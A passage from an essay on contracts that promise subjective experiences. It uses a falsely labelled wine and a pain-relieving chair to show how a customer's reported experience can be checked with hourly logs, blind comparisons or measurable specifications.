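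Clients often want both an experience and something else. Suppose a diner orders a Burgundy they will enjoy, but is served a cheaper wine with a false label and enjoys that. The restaurant has provided the enjoyment but not the Burgundy, and the diner's enjoyment is not evidence of where the wine came from.

Promising an experience causes trouble for contractors too. The customer is the best witness to the pain, but has a reason to exaggerate it if a complaint brings a refund, just as Cranage could have pretended to dislike the portrait. Tomašev and colleagues expect highly subjective tasks to need repeated feedback from the person whose preferences matter. For the chair, the customer could note any pain every hour during a two-week trial, instead of judging from memory at the end. The maker could also send two similar cushions without revealing which was the expensive one. If this still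 relies too much on the customer's word, the maker can promise only a specific seat height and back shape, which anyone can measure, and leave the customer to judge beforehand whether such a chair is likely to help.
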